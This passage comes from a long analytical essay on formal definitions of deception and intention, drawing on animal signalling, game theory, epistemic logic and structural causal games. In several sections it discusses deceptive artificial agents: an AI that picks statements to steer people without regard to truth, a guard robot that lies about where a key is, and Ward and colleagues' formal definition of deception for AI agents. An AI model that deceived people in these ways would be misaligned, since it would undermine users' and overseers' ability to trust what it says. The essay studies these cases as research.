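Krstić holds that only the third and fourth conditions are necessary, and that together they are sufficient. If a harmless passer-by takes the snake for dead, the snake has deceived him too. The first two conditions explain why the behaviour exists.

Krstić wants to separate the result of a behaviour from its function. A person may know that something works without knowing that it works by misleading. In Renaissance Venice, women used an extract of belladonna to dilate their pupils and look more beautiful. Krstić cites modern research suggesting that large pupils attract men because they are a sign of sexual arousal. If so, the drops worked by giving a false impression, which the women could not have intended because they didn't know why large pupils were attractive. He calls the women "deceptive" but not "deceitful",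 a word he reserves for people who intend to mislead.

The drops are a good example of how someone could deceive without intending to, but only if they attracted men by misleading them. Men might simply have liked large pupils, as they might like blue eyes. We would also have to show that the men's credences became less accurate, since a man could respond to large pupils without becoming more confident of anything. The heavy scales are a clearer case, because they can't bring in extra money without giving a false weight.

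Krstić's way of identifying functions is also open to question. He follows a theory on which a trait's function is the first thing it does in the sequence that leads to the benefit. On this theory, the heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is only a result. But playing dead first makes the snake look dead and then misleads the predator, just as the heart first beats and then circulates the blood. He would need to explain why misleading the predator is the function rather than a result.

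### Exploiting a useful response

Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, objects that Artiga and Paternotte's first account may count too much as deception. Suppose a species has only one alarm call for two kinds of predator. Whichever predator is present, the call also raises the probability of the other, so it misinforms by Skyrms's test. If the call exists because of the state it produces in its hearers, it appears to have the function of misinforming them, even though the caller is being as helpful as it can with a single call.

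As Birch recognises, the objection works only if we combine the functional account with Skyrms's test. Artiga and Paternotte leave open what misinformation is. If misinformation instead requires a loss of accuracy, the call doesn't misinform anyone, for the same reason that seeing the empty third cup doesn't.

Birch's own account starts from why the receiver responds as it does. A signal is deceptive if it makes the receiver do something that is useful in a different situation, and the receiver does it only because the signal makes that situation more probable. Selection must also have maintained the signalling strategy at least partly because of the response's effects. A male firefly flies towards a predator's flash because flying towards mates has been useful. So Birch can call the flash deceptive without deciding whether it makes the male's probabilities less accurate.

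Birch designed this account to allow for altruistic deception. John Maynard Smith and David Harper, who wrote an influential book on animal signals, rule it out by requiring that the deceiver benefit at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis allow it if the sender's genes benefit through its relatives. Artiga and Paternotte argue for it by analogy with white lies, but Birch gives little weight to how people ordinarily use the word "deception". He cares more that a definition shouldn't discourage biologists from looking for cases of it, and he thinks he has found one.

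Southern pied babblers are birds that live in family groups in southern Africa. Adults make a purring call when they bring food to the nest, and the young learn to connect the call with food. Researchers found that hungry nestlings were more likely to beg when they heard the call, and that they learned the connection faster when recordings of it were played at every feed. After the young leave the nest, adults also make the call just after an alarm, when they have no food, and the fledglings move towards them and away from the predator. Birch concludes that the adults deceive the fledglings for their own good. He is less sure that this is biologically altruistic, because nobody has shown that calling reduces the adults' chances of surviving or breeding.

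His conclusion depends on fledglings responding only because of food. But fledglings that follow the call after an alarm are more likely to survive, and they may pass on whatever made them quick to learn it. If this has happened for many generations, escaping predators is also part of the reason young babblers respond to the call. The call would then be ambiguous, meaning something like "come here", and would no longer be deceptive on Birch's account. Experiments on what individual nestlings learn can't rule this out.

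### Can a fair arrangement include deception?

All these accounts apply to one signal, trait or strategy at a time. Martínez thinks it is a mistake to judge a signal on its own when it belongs to a code that sender and receiver maintain together. He returns to Skyrms's mating game with three types of female. Terrestrial and amphibious females do best on the beach, but males would choose dry land or the water if they knew a female's type.

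| Arrangement | Female's average payoff | Male's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best for females | 10 | 8.67 |
| Martínez's compromise | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| Best for males | 4.67 | 10 |

The compromise is exactly halfway between the other two arrangements for both parties. Terrestrial females give the "dry land" call 30% of the time and the "beach" call 70%. Amphibious females give the "water" call 70% of the time and the "beach" call 30%. Aquatic females always give the "water" call. Males follow the call.

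A male who hears the "beach" call should therefore be 70% confident that the female is terrestrial and 30% confident that she is amphibious. If she is amphibious, the call has lowered his credence in the truth from 1/3 to 0.3 and raised his logarithmic penalty from 1.10 to 1.20 and his Brier penalty from 0.67 to 0.98. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type. Her call is deceptive by Skyrms's standard, and Martínez accepts that it is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's accuracy measures. But he finds it awkward to say that females manipulate males in an arrangement that treats both equally well. He adds that if anyone is manipulating anyone, males can do it too, by refusing to do what females want until the signals suit them.

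One reply draws on Martínez's own mathematics. He notes that a sender who reveals the exact state and a receiver who does the mixing can produce any such pattern of outcomes. Every female could announce her true type, and males could choose to take 70% of terrestrial females and 30% of amphibious females to the beach. Everyone would get the same average payoff as before, and no signal would mislead anyone. So we can't tell from an arrangement's fairness whether it includes misleading signals. For example, two friends may have a fair arrangement at cards while cheating each other equally often.

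The functional view can partly accept his objection. The "beach" call can work without making the male less accurate, since he would still go to the beach if terrestrial and amphibious females used it equally often. The call's function seems to be to hide the female's type, and the loss of accuracy is a by-product of how often each type uses it. It would count as deceptive under Artiga and Paternotte's clause about keeping information from someone, but perhaps not under their clause about misinforming. It is also unclear what would give the call any function. As Martínez says, the compromise isn't reachable as an equilibrium. Amphibious females would do better by always giving the "beach" call, so the arrangement would need some agreement to sustain it.

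A LessWrong post, *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, accepts that a single signal can be deceptive even if it belongs to a shared code. The post distinguishes signals that help receivers make their own decisions from signals that serve to control those decisions. In its example, a public health agency advises people not to buy face masks because it wants to save the supply for doctors. One reader replied that the agency would lose credibility and have less influence next time. Another pointed out that deceivers usually depend on other people's honesty. If most senders use a code in a way that helps those who trust it, a few can exploit that trust, and receivers must either put up with being misled or lose much of the value of the honest messages. In Martínez's example, every female follows the same rule, so there is no honest majority to exploit, which may be why it seems odd to call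 any of them a deceiver.

### The first lie

A functional account depends on a history, so it does not easily cover first cases. Suppose the first person ever to lie tells her neighbour that there is a lion by the river, so that she can keep the fish for herself, and he believes her. She has clearly deceived him, although there were no earlier lies whose success could explain hers.

One response is that her intention supplies the function. Artiga and Paternotte point out that a screwdriver's function is to drive screws because someone made it for that purpose, even if nobody ever uses it. They say that Bill Clinton's denial of sexual relations with "that woman" likewise had the function of producing a false belief because he intended it to. They contrast their view with Smith's. He thinks that only copies of earlier items can have functions, so a one-off intention can't provide one.

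This gives the right answer for the first lie, but it relies on the very intention that the functional account was supposed to replace. The account then has two sources of function, selection and intention, which matters for whether function can unify all deception. Krstić also needs intention as a source. He says that everyone who is deceitful is also deceptive, so every intentional attempt to mislead must have the function of misleading. But the theory of function he adopts depends on what a behaviour has done in the past, and nobody had lied before the first lie. He could reply that lying developed from older kinds of deceptive behaviour and inherited their function, but the first of those behaviours raises the same problem. Birch avoids the problem by limiting his account to biological strategies, saying that one-off signals are of no particular interest to behavioural ecologists.

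Artiga and Paternotte accept that the first time an animal signal misleads, it isn't deception. If a sudden mutation made part of a population misuse a signal, they would call it something like a collective error. The signal would become deceptive only after selection had favoured it for misleading others. Fallis and Lewis can count it as deception earlier, because they consider whether the signal is doing well enough to spread as well as whether it has already spread.

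The first predatory fireflies to flash mislead their prey the most, yet on the functional account their flashes aren't deceptive, because flashing hasn't yet acquired the function of misleading. By the time it has, the prey may have adapted. If every predator flashes by then, a flash no longer misleads adapted prey under the accuracy rules, so it still isn't deceptive. On this combination of views, a flash can be deceptive only after it has misled prey often enough to have a function but before the prey's expectations catch up, or when too few predators flash for the signal to become informative.

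### Passing on a false story

Fallis defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading someone. Chadwick and Stanyer distinguish disinformation from misinformation by intention. The two definitions usually give the same result for the person who makes up a story, but they can give different results for someone who passes it on.

Suppose Dora wants an empty carriage, so she posts a false notice that the five o'clock train is cancelled. Ben believes it and forwards it to Carol, who stays at home. If disinformation depends on the sender's intention, the notice was disinformation when Dora posted it and misinformation when Ben sent it, even though the wording was the same. If it depends on function, the notice can remain disinformation throughout because Dora made it to mislead, just as a screwdriver is still a screwdriver when someone uses it to open a tin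 of paint.

Ben forwards the notice to tell Carol something useful, so misleading her is neither his intention nor the function of his act. He is like a shop assistant who honestly reads out the weight from a scale that reads too high. On the functional account, the reading is deceptive but the assistant isn't. This seems the right way to describe honest forwarding, and it also explains why Carol's staying at home is no accident. Dora's notice reached her because it had fooled Ben, as Dora designed it to.

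But the function of a copy can't depend only on who wrote the original. Suppose Ben recognises the notice as a hoax and sends it to Carol with a warning, but she reads only the notice and ends up with the same false belief. This time the notice didn't reach her by fooling anyone. Ben included it so that she would know what to ignore. Krstić says that playing dead can have the function of misleading when a snake in danger does it, but not when an actor does it in a play. Something similar seems true here. This copy exists because Ben wanted to protect Carol from the story, whereas the copy he forwarded honestly exists because the story had already fooled him.

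It is harder to say whether a story that starts honestly can acquire the function of misleading. Suppose the train is only ten minutes late, but a passenger misreads the board and posts that it is cancelled. Each reader of this post passes it on to 1.5 others on average, and each reader of the correct report to only 0.5. If both reports start with 100 readers, the fifth round of forwarding brings the false one about 759 new readers and the true one about 3. The false report outlasted the true one because people believed it and found it alarming, and the belief was false. On a loose reading of "function", this turns an honest mistake into disinformation, as it would almost any popular falsehood.

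A stricter reading would require the falsehood to explain why the false information persisted. The heavy scales meet this test, since an accurate scale would not have brought in the extra money. The rumour doesn't, because a report of a real cancellation would presumably have spread just as fast. On this reading, the rumour remains misinformation however many people forward it, unless someone starts spreading it because it is false.

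## How can a sender's expectation of misleading be measured?

A functional account has trouble with the first lie, which has no history, unless it includes the liar's intention. We can also judge a single speaker by the effect he expects his words to have. We can use the same measures of accuracy or benefit as before, but calculate them from the sender's credences instead of from the truth.

### Information that never arrives

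The commenter who distinguished the two senses under *Formalizing Deception* outlined a formula for the intent sense. Suppose Ben sends Carol a set of information, T, but part of it, L(T), gets lost on the way. Ben knows which part, and he can't send anything more. He predicts Carol's total utility over the rest of her life (Ua), and what it would have been if all of T had reached her (Ut). According to the comment, L(T) is deceptive if and only if Ua < Ut.

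The focus on lost information is presumably meant to isolate the intent sense. Lost information has no effect on Carol, so only Ben's expectations could make it deceptive.

But the inequality is reversed. Suppose Ben honestly texts "five", the text doesn't arrive, and catching the train is worth 1 to Carol. Without the text she picks a time at random, so Ua is 0.5. With it she would go at five, which Ben thinks is 90% likely to be right, so Ut is 0.9. Since Ua is less than Ut, his honest text is deceptive under the condition as written. If he had texted "six" to mislead her, Ut would have been 0.1, and his lie would not have counted as deceptive. The condition should be Ut < Ua, which means Ben expects the information to leave Carol worse off.

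The comment describes L(T) as information Ben tried and failed to send. The original inequality would make more sense if he had withheld L(T) on purpose, because it would then mean that he expected his silence to hurt her.

The corrected formula still doesn't cover messages that arrive. If Carol receives everything, L(T) is empty and Ua equals Ut, so a lie that reaches her never counts as deceptive. We can fix this by comparing her predicted utility with and without any part of the message, whether or not it arrived. This turns the formula into the all-knowing observer's test, with Ben's beliefs in place of Judy's knowledge. Ben should also make his predictions when he sends the message. In the comment he makes them after the loss, so if he had discovered in the meantime that "five" was wrong, his honest text would count as deceptive.

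A more serious problem is that the formula measures Carol's welfare, not her beliefs. It counts Ben's statement as deceptive if he truthfully tells her how a novel ends, expecting this to spoil it for her. It doesn't count his statement as deceptive if he falsely tells her that her speech went well, expecting this to cheer her up.

### Expecting someone to be more surprised

The LessWrong post *a criteron for deception* [sic] uses beliefs instead of welfare. It defines deception as "misinformation on expectation", so passing on a falsehood one believes isn't deceptive. The post gives two versions of the rule.

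In the divergence version, a statement is deceptive if the speaker expects it to move the hearer's credences further from her own. The post measures this distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the speaker's credence in each possibility is *p* and the hearer's is *q*, the divergence is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all the possibilities. It is 0 when their credences match.

In the surprise version, a statement is deceptive if the speaker expects it to make the hearer more surprised to learn the truth. The hearer's surprise is −log *q*, where *q* is his credence in what turns out to be true, so it is the same as the logarithmic penalty. If ω is the true state and *s* is the statement, the condition is

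E[−log *q*(ω given *s*)] > E[−log *q*(ω)],

where the speaker works out both expectations from her own beliefs about the world and about the hearer.

The two versions usually agree. The divergence equals the sum of *p* log *p* minus the sum of *p* log *q*. The first sum depends only on the speaker's credences, so it cancels out when we compare the divergence before and after the statement, leaving the change in the surprise she expects. But this works only if she thinks the truth affects the hearer's beliefs through her alone.

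The post illustrates the exception with a patient who describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist. Because he doesn't know any cardiology, he expects the cardiologist to become confident of some diagnosis that he doesn't currently consider likely. He therefore expects her credences to move away from his but towards the truth.

Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and the patient and the cardiologist both start with a credence of 1/4 in each. The patient expects the cardiologist to end up with a credence of 0.7 in one diagnosis and 0.1 in each of the others, and he thinks there is a 70% chance that the diagnosis she favours will be right. Using logarithms to base 2, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.62, whichever diagnosis she favours, but her expected surprise falls from 2 to 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 3.32, or about 1.36. The patient therefore deceives his doctor according to the divergence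 version but not the surprise version. The surprise version is clearly better, since we consult experts because we expect them to reach conclusions that we couldn't reach ourselves.

### Scoring the train cases

With logarithms to base 2, the unit of surprise is the *bit*. One bit is the surprise of learning the result of a fair coin toss.

Carol starts with a credence of 0.5 in each time, so learning the truth would give her 1 bit of surprise. After Ben speaks, her credence is 0.8 in the time he names and 0.2 in the other.

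- If he names the right time, her surprise at the truth is −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits, a change of −0.68.
- If he names the wrong time, it is −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits, a change of +1.32.

Ben doesn't know which of these will happen, but he is 90% confident in five. The change he expects is therefore

- 0.9 × 1.32 + 0.1 × (−0.68) = +1.12 bits if he says "six";
- 0.9 × (−0.68) + 0.1 × 1.32 = −0.48 bits if he says "five".

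| Case | Ben says | Train leaves at | Actual change in bits | Change Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and misleading | "Six" | Five | +1.32 | +1.12 |
| Intended but not misleading | "Six" | Six | −0.68 | +1.12 |
| Misleading but not intended | "Five" | Six | +1.32 | −0.48 |
| Neither | "Five" | Five | −0.68 | −0.48 |

The divergence version gives the same expected changes, because Carol responds to Ben's words the same way no matter when the train leaves. If he says "six", the divergence between their credences rises from 0.53 to 1.65 bits. If he says "five", it falls to 0.05 bits.

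In these four cases, the sign of the expected change matches Ben's aim, but it wouldn't if he were less confident. If his credence in the time he names is *c*, the change he expects is 1.32 − 2*c*, which is negative only if *c* is more than 0.66. Suppose he is 60% confident in six and says "six" because he thinks it more likely. He expects Carol's surprise to rise by 0.12 bits, so his statement is deceptive by this measure.

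This is less strange than it sounds, because Carol will treat Ben's answer as 80% reliable and he knows it is less reliable than that. He is a bit like Michael, who vouched for a bridge without knowing whether it was safe. Using the Brier rule instead of the logarithmic rule hardly changes the result, since Ben would have to be 65% confident. But if he has time to shout only one word, shouting "six" raises Carol's chance of catching her train from 50% to 60%, and the corrected version of the commenter's formula would count his answer as helpful.

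### What the speaker needs to know

The post's rule is meant to cover statements that are literally true as well. For example, someone says that a politician "is letting violent criminals run free in the streets", when all the politician did was reject a proposal for longer minimum sentences seven years ago. We only need to ask whether the speaker expects the words to give people a picture he knows is inaccurate, not what counts as a violent criminal or as running free. The same words could be harmless if he expected people to see through them. The post gives the example of someone who claims to have come in the "top 400" of a competition. He almost certainly came 301st or lower, since otherwise he would have said "top 300".

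The author also presents the rule as a way to avoid questions about intention. The author means it to apply to anything that models the world, models how others see it, and uses both models to choose what to show them. This could include an AI system whose internal workings don't resemble human intentions.

One of the author's examples doesn't fit these conditions. In it, a system treats people as a game to win and works out which statements will make them do what it wants, without considering whether the statements are true. Such a system might predict what people will do without representing what they believe. It would then have no expectation about how surprised they would be by the truth, so the rule couldn't classify its statements, however misleading they were. We could still measure the statements' effect on people, but that would measure deception in the effect sense.

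The rule also misclassifies the hostile witness who tells the seeker "south" when the object is to his north. If she knows how he will reason, she can foresee that her answer will raise his credence in the truth. She therefore hasn't deceived him under the surprise version, although she spoke to send him the wrong way.

### Sobel's definitions

Sobel avoids this result by comparing a message with the other messages the sender could have sent, rather than with what the receiver believed beforehand. In his basic model, the sender knows the true state, θ. He defines lying so that it depends only on the accepted meaning of her words, but deception also depends on her model of how the receiver will interpret them. Let *q*ₘ be the credences she expects the receiver to have after message *m*, and *q*ₙ those she expects after another message, *n*.

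| Message *m* is | Condition |
|---|---|
| A lie | Its accepted meaning is "the state is in Θ₀", and θ is not in Θ₀ |
| Deceptive | For some *n* that would leave the receiver with some credence in θ, *q*ₘ = *p* × *q*ₙ + (1 − *p*) × *r*, where 0 ≤ *p* < 1 and *r* gives θ no credence |
| Strongly deceptive | For some *n* that would lead to different credences, *q*ₙ = *p* × *q*ₘ + (1 − *p*) × certainty in θ, where 0 ≤ *p* < 1 |
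| Damaging | For some *n*, the receiver's response to *n* would give him a higher payoff in θ than his response to *m* |
| A bluff | It is deceptive, and some other choice would have been better for the sender if the receiver had known θ |

A deceptive message leaves the receiver with a mixture of the credences he would have had after *n* and credences that rule out the truth. The true state loses at least as large a proportion of its credence as any other state he would have considered possible after *n*. A message is strongly deceptive if *n* would have moved his credences from *q*ₘ directly towards certainty in the truth.

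The hostile witness meets both conditions. If she had said "north", the seeker's credences would have been 2/3 in north and 1/3 in south. Because she says "south", they are 1/3 in north and 2/3 in south.

Sobel also applies the definitions to a game by the economist Kristóf Madarász, described here with some figures added. A manager's project is equally likely to have succeeded or failed, and only she knows which. She gets a bonus of 1 for reporting success, but pays a penalty of 2 if an audit shows that her report was false. Head office has to estimate the project's success on a scale from 0 to 1. It loses the square of its error, plus the cost of any audit.

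Suppose managers whose projects failed report success half the time, while successful managers always do. Head office should then give a report of success a credence of 2/3. Without an audit, its expected loss is 2/9, so it should pay for any audit that costs less than that. If half of audits cost less than 2/9, a manager who falsely reports success has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, the same as for reporting failure. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

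A false report of success is a lie. It is also deceptive, because it leaves head office with a credence of only 1/3 in failure, whereas an honest report would have made it certain of failure. And it is damaging, because head office either pays for an audit or loses 4/9 by estimating 2/3 when the truth is 0, and it would have lost nothing with an honest report.

Sobel calls the false report a bluff as well, because the manager wouldn't have made it if head office had known the truth. But this doesn't seem to follow from his definition. If head office knew that the project had failed, it would have no reason to pay for an audit, and the manager would keep her bonus. The report is a bluff only if she would have to pay the penalty even without an audit. Poker is a clearer example, since a player with a poor hand wouldn't bet heavily if her opponents could see her cards.

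Lies need not deceive anyone, as when sellers always exaggerate the quality of their goods and buyers correct for the exaggeration. But a receiver who takes every statement literally will give the truth no credence after hearing a lie.

#### Which alternative should we compare?

Sobel considers using the receiver's prior beliefs as the baseline, as *A criterion for deception* does, and gives two reasons against it. First, a message could count as deceptive even if the receiver would have believed the same thing whatever the sender said. Second, if the receiver responded badly to every message, the sender could not avoid deceiving him. On Sobel's definition, a sender with a finite number of messages to choose from can always avoid deceiving the receiver.

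The disadvantage is that many half-truths count as deceptive. Suppose the street performer tells you that the third cup is empty, when she could have told you that the ball is under the first. Your credences become 1/2, 1/2 and 0 instead of 1, 0 and 0. By Sobel's definition she has deceived you, even though her statement reduces your surprise at the truth from 1.58 bits to 1 bit. Sobel concedes that his definition may permit "too much" deception. Whether we agree that the performer deceived you probably depends on whether we think she owed you the whole truth.

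#### When must deception do damage?

A deceptive message can lead to a better decision. Suppose a patient has illness A. One drug cures A and C, and another cures only B. His doctor could tell him one of two things. The first would leave him with credences of 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B, and he would take the wrong drug. The second would leave him with 0.2 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.5 in C, and he would take the right one. The second message is deceptive because, compared with the first, it halves his credence in A and raises his credence in C, which he doesn't have.

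Sobel shows that this can't happen if each state has its own right act and every other act yields nothing. In that case, for any deceptive message, the receiver would do at least as well after some other message. The patient's case is different because one drug is right for two illnesses.

Strong deception is more closely connected with damage. If a receiver's credences move directly towards the truth, his best act can't become worse for him in the true state. So a strongly deceptive message must do damage if the receiver responds optimally and no act is best for him after both that message and the alternative. For example, the seeker walks south and gets nothing, but would have walked north and got 2 if the witness had said "north".

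Sobel also shows that when the sender and receiver always have the same payoffs, the sender may deceive the receiver in equilibrium but can't damage him, because she chooses the message that is best for both of them.

### Expecting an effect without aiming at it

Sobel describes deception informally as a "deliberate attempt" to induce incorrect beliefs, but his formal definition includes only the beliefs that the sender expects. The same is true of *a criteron for deception*. If Ben calls "six!" to his sister within Carol's earshot, and his and Carol's credences are the same as in the train cases, he expects a change of +1.12 bits whether or not he wants to mislead Carol. This may be acceptable on the post's own view, since a footnote describes intentionality as "more of a convenient fiction than a foundational property of agents like us".

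Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, had each sender advise a receiver which of two options would earn the receiver more money. Option A was better for the receiver and option B for the sender, but the receiver knew nothing about the payoffs. Sutter then asked each sender which option she expected the receiver to choose. He counted a sender as deceptive if she expected the receiver to choose B, even if she had truthfully recommended A.

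When the sender stood to gain €10 from option B, 59% of senders lied, but 89% expected the receiver to choose B. Most of the difference came from senders who told the truth but expected the receiver not to follow it. Sutter recognised that some of them might be innocent. For example, they might have told the truth on principle, or thought the receiver would choose B whatever they said. Senders who thought the receiver would choose B regardless didn't expect their message to have any effect, so it wouldn't be deceptive under either Sobel's definition or the surprise version. When Sutter had teams play the game and recorded their discussions, he found that the vast majority of teams that told the truth intended to deceive.

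Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, tested individual senders with a second game that had the same payoffs, but in which the sender's message determined which option both players got. Around 40% of the senders who had told the truth while expecting the receiver to choose B also told the truth in this game, although it cost them money. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues call these senders "pessimistic" truth-tellers and conclude that they hadn't aimed to deceive.

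This may be too generous to some senders. A sender who refuses to lie but is willing to profit when the truth isn't believed would also tell the truth in both games. Senders may also have misreported their expectations, since nobody paid them to answer accurately. Still, some of the 40% were probably honest people who didn't expect the receiver to trust them. If such a sender thinks the receiver will do the opposite of what she recommends, she expects the truth to mislead him and a lie to inform him. Both Sobel's definition and the surprise version would then count her honest message as deceptive, and she could avoid deceiving him only by lying.

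## When is a false belief intended rather than merely foreseen?

When Ben calls "six!" to his sister, he expects Carol to overhear and go to the platform at the wrong time. Suppose he would be glad if Carol didn't. If deception is just expected misinformation, he is as much a deceiver as if he had hoped to mislead her.

Ben's regret doesn't make the difference. A salesman who hides a car's faulty brakes may sincerely wish that the buyer knew about them and wanted the car anyway, but he still means to mislead the buyer, because the sale depends on the buyer thinking the brakes are sound. Ben's call, by contrast, achieves its purpose as long as his sister hears it, whatever Carol concludes from it. So a definition of the intent sense has to represent what an act is for, as well as what the agent expects from it.

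### Lying, bluffing and telling the truth

Sakama and Caminada studied intended deception separately in their logic of 2010. Sakama kept it separate in a later account, which builds on Hans van Ditmarsch's formalization of lying. This account uses dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how announcements change what people believe. Fowler, Thieme and Licato, in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, explain two of its axioms. In simplified notation, the basic expressions are:

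- B(Ben, φ): Ben believes φ;
- [truth(Ben, φ)] ψ: ψ holds after Ben announces φ, believing it;
- [lie(Ben, φ)] ψ: ψ holds after Ben announces φ, believing it to be false.

"Truth" here means sincerity, so Ben's honest mistake about the train is a truthful announcement. The axiom for a hearer who trusts the speaker makes these two statements equivalent:

- [lie(Ben, φ)] B(Carol, ψ);
- if B(Ben, not φ), then B(Carol, [truth(Ben, φ)] ψ).

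Under this axiom, Carol believes ψ after Ben's lie if she thinks ψ would hold after a sincere announcement of φ. Suppose φ and ψ are both "Carol's train leaves at six". Ben's announcement can't change the timetable, so the lie works as long as Carol already thinks that if Ben believes the train leaves at six, it does. A matching axiom covers Ben. He knows he lied, so he works out what would hold after a lie, and he still believes the train leaves at five.

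The logic also allows for sceptical hearers, who accept an announcement only if it is consistent with what they already believe. If Carol has read the timetable and is sure of five, Ben's "six" won't change her mind. But belief in this logic is all or nothing, so neither kind of hearer is much like the Carol who gives 80% credence to whatever Ben says.

Sakama distinguishes types of deception by what the speaker believes about his own words.

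| Type of deception | The speaker believes that what he says is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By lying | False | Ben says "six" to mislead Carol |
| By bluffing | Neither true nor false, because he has no view | Michael vouches for a bridge he knows nothing about |
| By telling the truth | True, but the hearer draws a false conclusion | Mary says that Valentino has been ill |

(This is not the same as a bluff in Sobel's sense.)

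None of these types requires an intention to mislead. According to Fowler and colleagues, Sakama's definition is closest to one on which a person deceives someone by causing them to believe a falsehood that the deceiver doesn't believe. This excludes Ben's honest mistake but includes Steffi's true remark about the Friday talk, which misled Paul. She didn't share his false belief, so by this definition she deceived him, although she had no idea that he would misunderstand. The definition also includes Ben's call to his sister.

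Sakama separates such cases from Mary's by adding an operator for intention. Intentional deception still has to succeed, but the speaker must also intend the hearer to have the false belief, as Mary does and Steffi and Ben don't.

He also describes *indirect* deception, in which false information passes from one person to another. For example, Dora falsely announces that the train is cancelled, without believing it, and Ben believes her. Ben then announces it to Carol, who believes him. Ben believes what he tells Carol, so his announcement is truthful in the logic's sense, and he doesn't deceive her, but Dora does, through him.

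Whether Dora does this intentionally depends on her plan. If she wanted an empty carriage, she wanted as many people as possible to believe the notice, including Carol. If she only wanted to keep Ben off the train, she may not even have foreseen that he would pass the notice on. The chain of announcements and beliefs is the same in both cases, and only the intention operator distinguishes them.

Fowler and colleagues use such an operator in a related logic. In their example, a robot guards a laboratory and a would-be thief asks it for the key. The robot has the key but wants to avoid a confrontation, so it tells him that it gave the key to the building's secretary. He believes this and stops asking. A twelve-line proof, which an automated reasoner can also produce, establishes that the robot deceived him. But one of the proof's assumptions is that the robot intends to deceive him. The proof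 shows how this intention leads to a successful deception, but it can't be used to determine whether the robot had the intention.

### Would the act still be worth doing?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that logics of this kind usually treat intention as a basic, undefined notion. They instead propose a test in which an agent intends an outcome of an act if some other act would be just as good for the agent once it is guaranteed to have the same outcome.

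In one example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car anyway.

We can apply the test to three versions of Ben by giving his reasons made-up values. Telling his sister the time is worth 3 to him if she doesn't already know it.

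- **Regretful Ben** loses 1 if Carol makes the mistake.
- **Deceptive Ben** gains 1 if Carol makes the mistake, and his sister already knows the time.
- **Opportunistic Ben** also gains 1 if Carol makes the mistake, but his sister doesn't know the time, and he finds shouting so embarrassing that it costs him 2.

| Version | Value of calling out | Value of silence | Silence, if his sister finds out anyway | Silence, if Carol makes the mistake anyway |
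|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regretful Ben | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Deceptive Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Opportunistic Ben | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Ben intends an effect of calling out if, with that effect guaranteed either way, staying silent would be at least as good. Regretful Ben therefore intends to inform his sister but not to mislead Carol, and deceptive Ben intends to mislead Carol. Opportunistic Ben is pleased that Carol will make the mistake, but he doesn't intend it. He would have called out without that benefit, and he wouldn't have called out for it alone.

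Sometimes no single effect passes the test on its own. Suppose shouting had no downside for opportunistic Ben. Calling out would then be worth 4, while silence would be worth 3 if his sister found out anyway, 1 if Carol made the mistake anyway, and 4 if both happened anyway. Ward and colleagues handle such cases by looking for the smallest set of effects that passes, so in this version Ben intends both. That seems right, because he would have called out for either reason alone.

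The test also counts a means to an end as intended. If the buyer were going to think the brakes were sound anyway, the salesman wouldn't need to hide the fault, so he intends the false belief even if he regrets it.

Whether an agent intends an effect depends on what the agent believes about the situation. In a well-known example used in the paper, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know they were the same man. An agent also can't intentionally cause something that it thinks will happen whatever it does.

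This helps with the honest sender in Sutter's experiment who expects the receiver to do the opposite of what she recommends. Suppose a lie would also lead him to choose the option that pays her more. A cunning sender would find the lie just as good as the truth, but the honest sender would still prefer to tell the truth, so on the simple version of the test she doesn't intend to mislead him.

Some people would not excuse regretful Ben. The test captures what lawyers call *direct* intent, but there is also *indirect* intent, which covers side effects the agent was almost certain would follow. That would include Carol's mistake if Ben was sure enough of it.

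### Deception in a structural causal game

A year earlier, *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) had used an older version of this test in a formal definition of deception for artificial agents. The definition is based on Carson's version of the traditional analysis.

A *structural causal game* is a network of variables joined by arrows. Some variables describe the world, some are the agents' decisions and some are their payoffs. The arrows show which variables affect which others, and what each agent can see when it decides. Each agent has a policy, a rule for choosing based on what it sees. Unlike an ordinary game, a structural causal game lets us ask what would happen if we changed one part of the network, for instance by letting an agent see something normally hidden from it.

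This is how Ward and colleagues define belief. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false. A sender then deceives a target about a statement if:

1. the sender intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes the statement, and it is false;
3. the sender doesn't believe the statement.

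Their main example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only its commander knows which. He chooses whether to defend or retreat. An enemy sees his choice and decides whether to attack, gaining 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone. The commander gains 2 if the enemy doesn't attack. He also gains 1 for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one.

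| Army | Defends, no attack | Defends, attack | Retreats, no attack | Retreats, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In one equilibrium, the commander always defends and the enemy attacks only if he retreats. A weak army gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the enemy would attack. The enemy learns nothing from seeing the army defend, so it leaves the army alone, which is the right choice nine times out of ten.

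Suppose the army is weak. The enemy acts as though it knew the army was strong, and it would have attacked if it had known the army was weak, so it has a false belief. The commander's policy of always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average, while an honest policy of retreating when weak would be worth 2.8. If the enemy were never going to attack, the honest policy would be worth 3 and he would switch to it, so he defends in order to prevent an attack. He doesn't believe that the army is strong, because he would do the same whether it was strong or weak. All the conditions hold, so he deceives the enemy.

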